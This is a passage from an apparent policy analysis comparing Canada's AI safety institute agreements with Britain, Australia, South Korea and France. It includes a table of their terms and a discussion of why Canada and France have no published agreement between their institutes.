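| Institutes named | Yes, though France's opened under another name | Yes | Yes | Referred to as each country's institute; the departments signed | Yes, and they signed it themselves |
| Information exchange | No specific promise on safety | On testing and standards | Regular, on abilities, risks and methods | Possible, on risks, tools and evaluations | Yes, on the same subjects |
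| Joint research | A general research call outside the institutes | Yes, with priorities to be chosen | No specific project | Possible, including on synthetic content and safeguards | To be explored |
| Joint tests | None | None, only shared expertise | To be explored | Joint work on methods, with no promise to test a model together | Joint work on methods to be explored |
| Staff exchange | None | Promised | To be explored | Possible | Not mentioned |
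| Shared computing | None between the institutes | Promised | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Confidentiality | No rules | No rules | Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports | Detailed rules for unclassified information | Not mentioned |
| Deadlines | None for safety work | None | None | 30 days for contacts, 180 for a work plan | Not mentioned |

None of these texts firmly commits the parties to test a model together. The joint tests that Canada has worked on came from the international network, which has no binding rules either. A detailed agreement can make joint testing easier by settling in advance who may see the results, but institutes can evidently test together without one.

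### What the agreements have produced

The French declaration has the clearest results, even though it is so vague on safety. The ten research projects are public, and their first papers should appear over the next few years. But the governments had announced the call before Trudeau and Macron met, so it might well have gone ahead without the declaration.

Canada's partnership with Britain has produced fewer public results. The pledge to the Alignment Project came a year after the partnership began and fits its aims, though BetaKit doesn't describe the pledge as a result of the partnership. When the two governments renewed the partnership, they mostly mentioned other agreements, and neither cited a joint study, a secondment or a model test. Some of the work may be secret, and the two institutes could be helping each other a great deal in private conversations, but governments usually mention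 their successes when they renew an agreement.

Canada and Australia had already led the network's research on synthetic content before they wrote their memorandum, and they agreed to build on that work. This was a good order, because the officials who wrote the memorandum already knew what their researchers needed from each other. However, the research agenda on synthetic content isn't evidence that the memorandum works, since it predates it. The two countries will be able to judge the memorandum better once they have carried out some of their work plan.

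The Korean memorandum is only five months old. It could reasonably be expected to produce a shared test or method by the end of 2027.

### Why the French link is different

Neither Canada nor France has publicly explained why its institute has no published agreement with the other, so any explanation is an inference.

INESIA may be harder to sign an agreement with, because a Canadian official seeking a memorandum might have to deal with the SGDSN, the DGE and four member bodies, and much of these bodies' joint work is about national security. The agreement on classified information would remove one obstacle when it takes effect, which could make a deal easier in 2027 than it was in 2025.

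This explanation is only partial. The Australian memorandum is between two departments, so ISED could sign a similar one with the DGE. That agreement could leave out classified work, as Canada and Australia did, and begin with the measurement problems that LNE and Inria study. INESIA's recent creation is no obstacle either, since Canada signed with Australia before the Australian institute opened.

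EU law may be another reason. French experts who evaluated a model for the European Commission would not be free to share the results with Ottawa, and French officials might prefer to spend their limited time on the AI Act. But the Act doesn't stop France from doing research with other countries. Britain's institute and Inria announced a partnership on AI safety in February 2024, when the Act was almost finished.

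Perhaps Canada and France think the network is enough. They already test models together and agree on methods there, and a separate channel between the two would take up the time of the same few people. The network's members also agreed at their July 2025 meeting in Canada to keep working together even though their governments' approaches were diverging, according to the head of the South Korean institute (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*).

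But Canada made separate agreements with Britain, Australia and South Korea even though they belong to the same network. The network is also slow when its members disagree. Some blocked a proposal to rename it at that July meeting, which delayed the change until December. If the Canadian and French institutes wanted to test how models answer people in Québec and in France, they wouldn't need approval from eight other members.

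The Five Eyes alliance makes it easier for Canada to cooperate with Britain and Australia, because Canada has shared intelligence with both for decades. But the alliance can't explain Canada's agreement with South Korea, which, like France, is not a member. South Korea also works mostly in a language that few Canadian officials speak, whereas French is an official language of Canada.

The simplest explanation may be that nobody has made an agreement between the institutes a priority. When Canadian and French leaders meet, they have defence contracts, aircraft, trade and the G7 to discuss. Carney left Paris in June 2026 with the agreement on classified information and news of a French order for two Canadian water bombers. His office's account of the visit mentioned Canada's new AI strategy and a video greeting to an AI conference in Lille, but neither institute.
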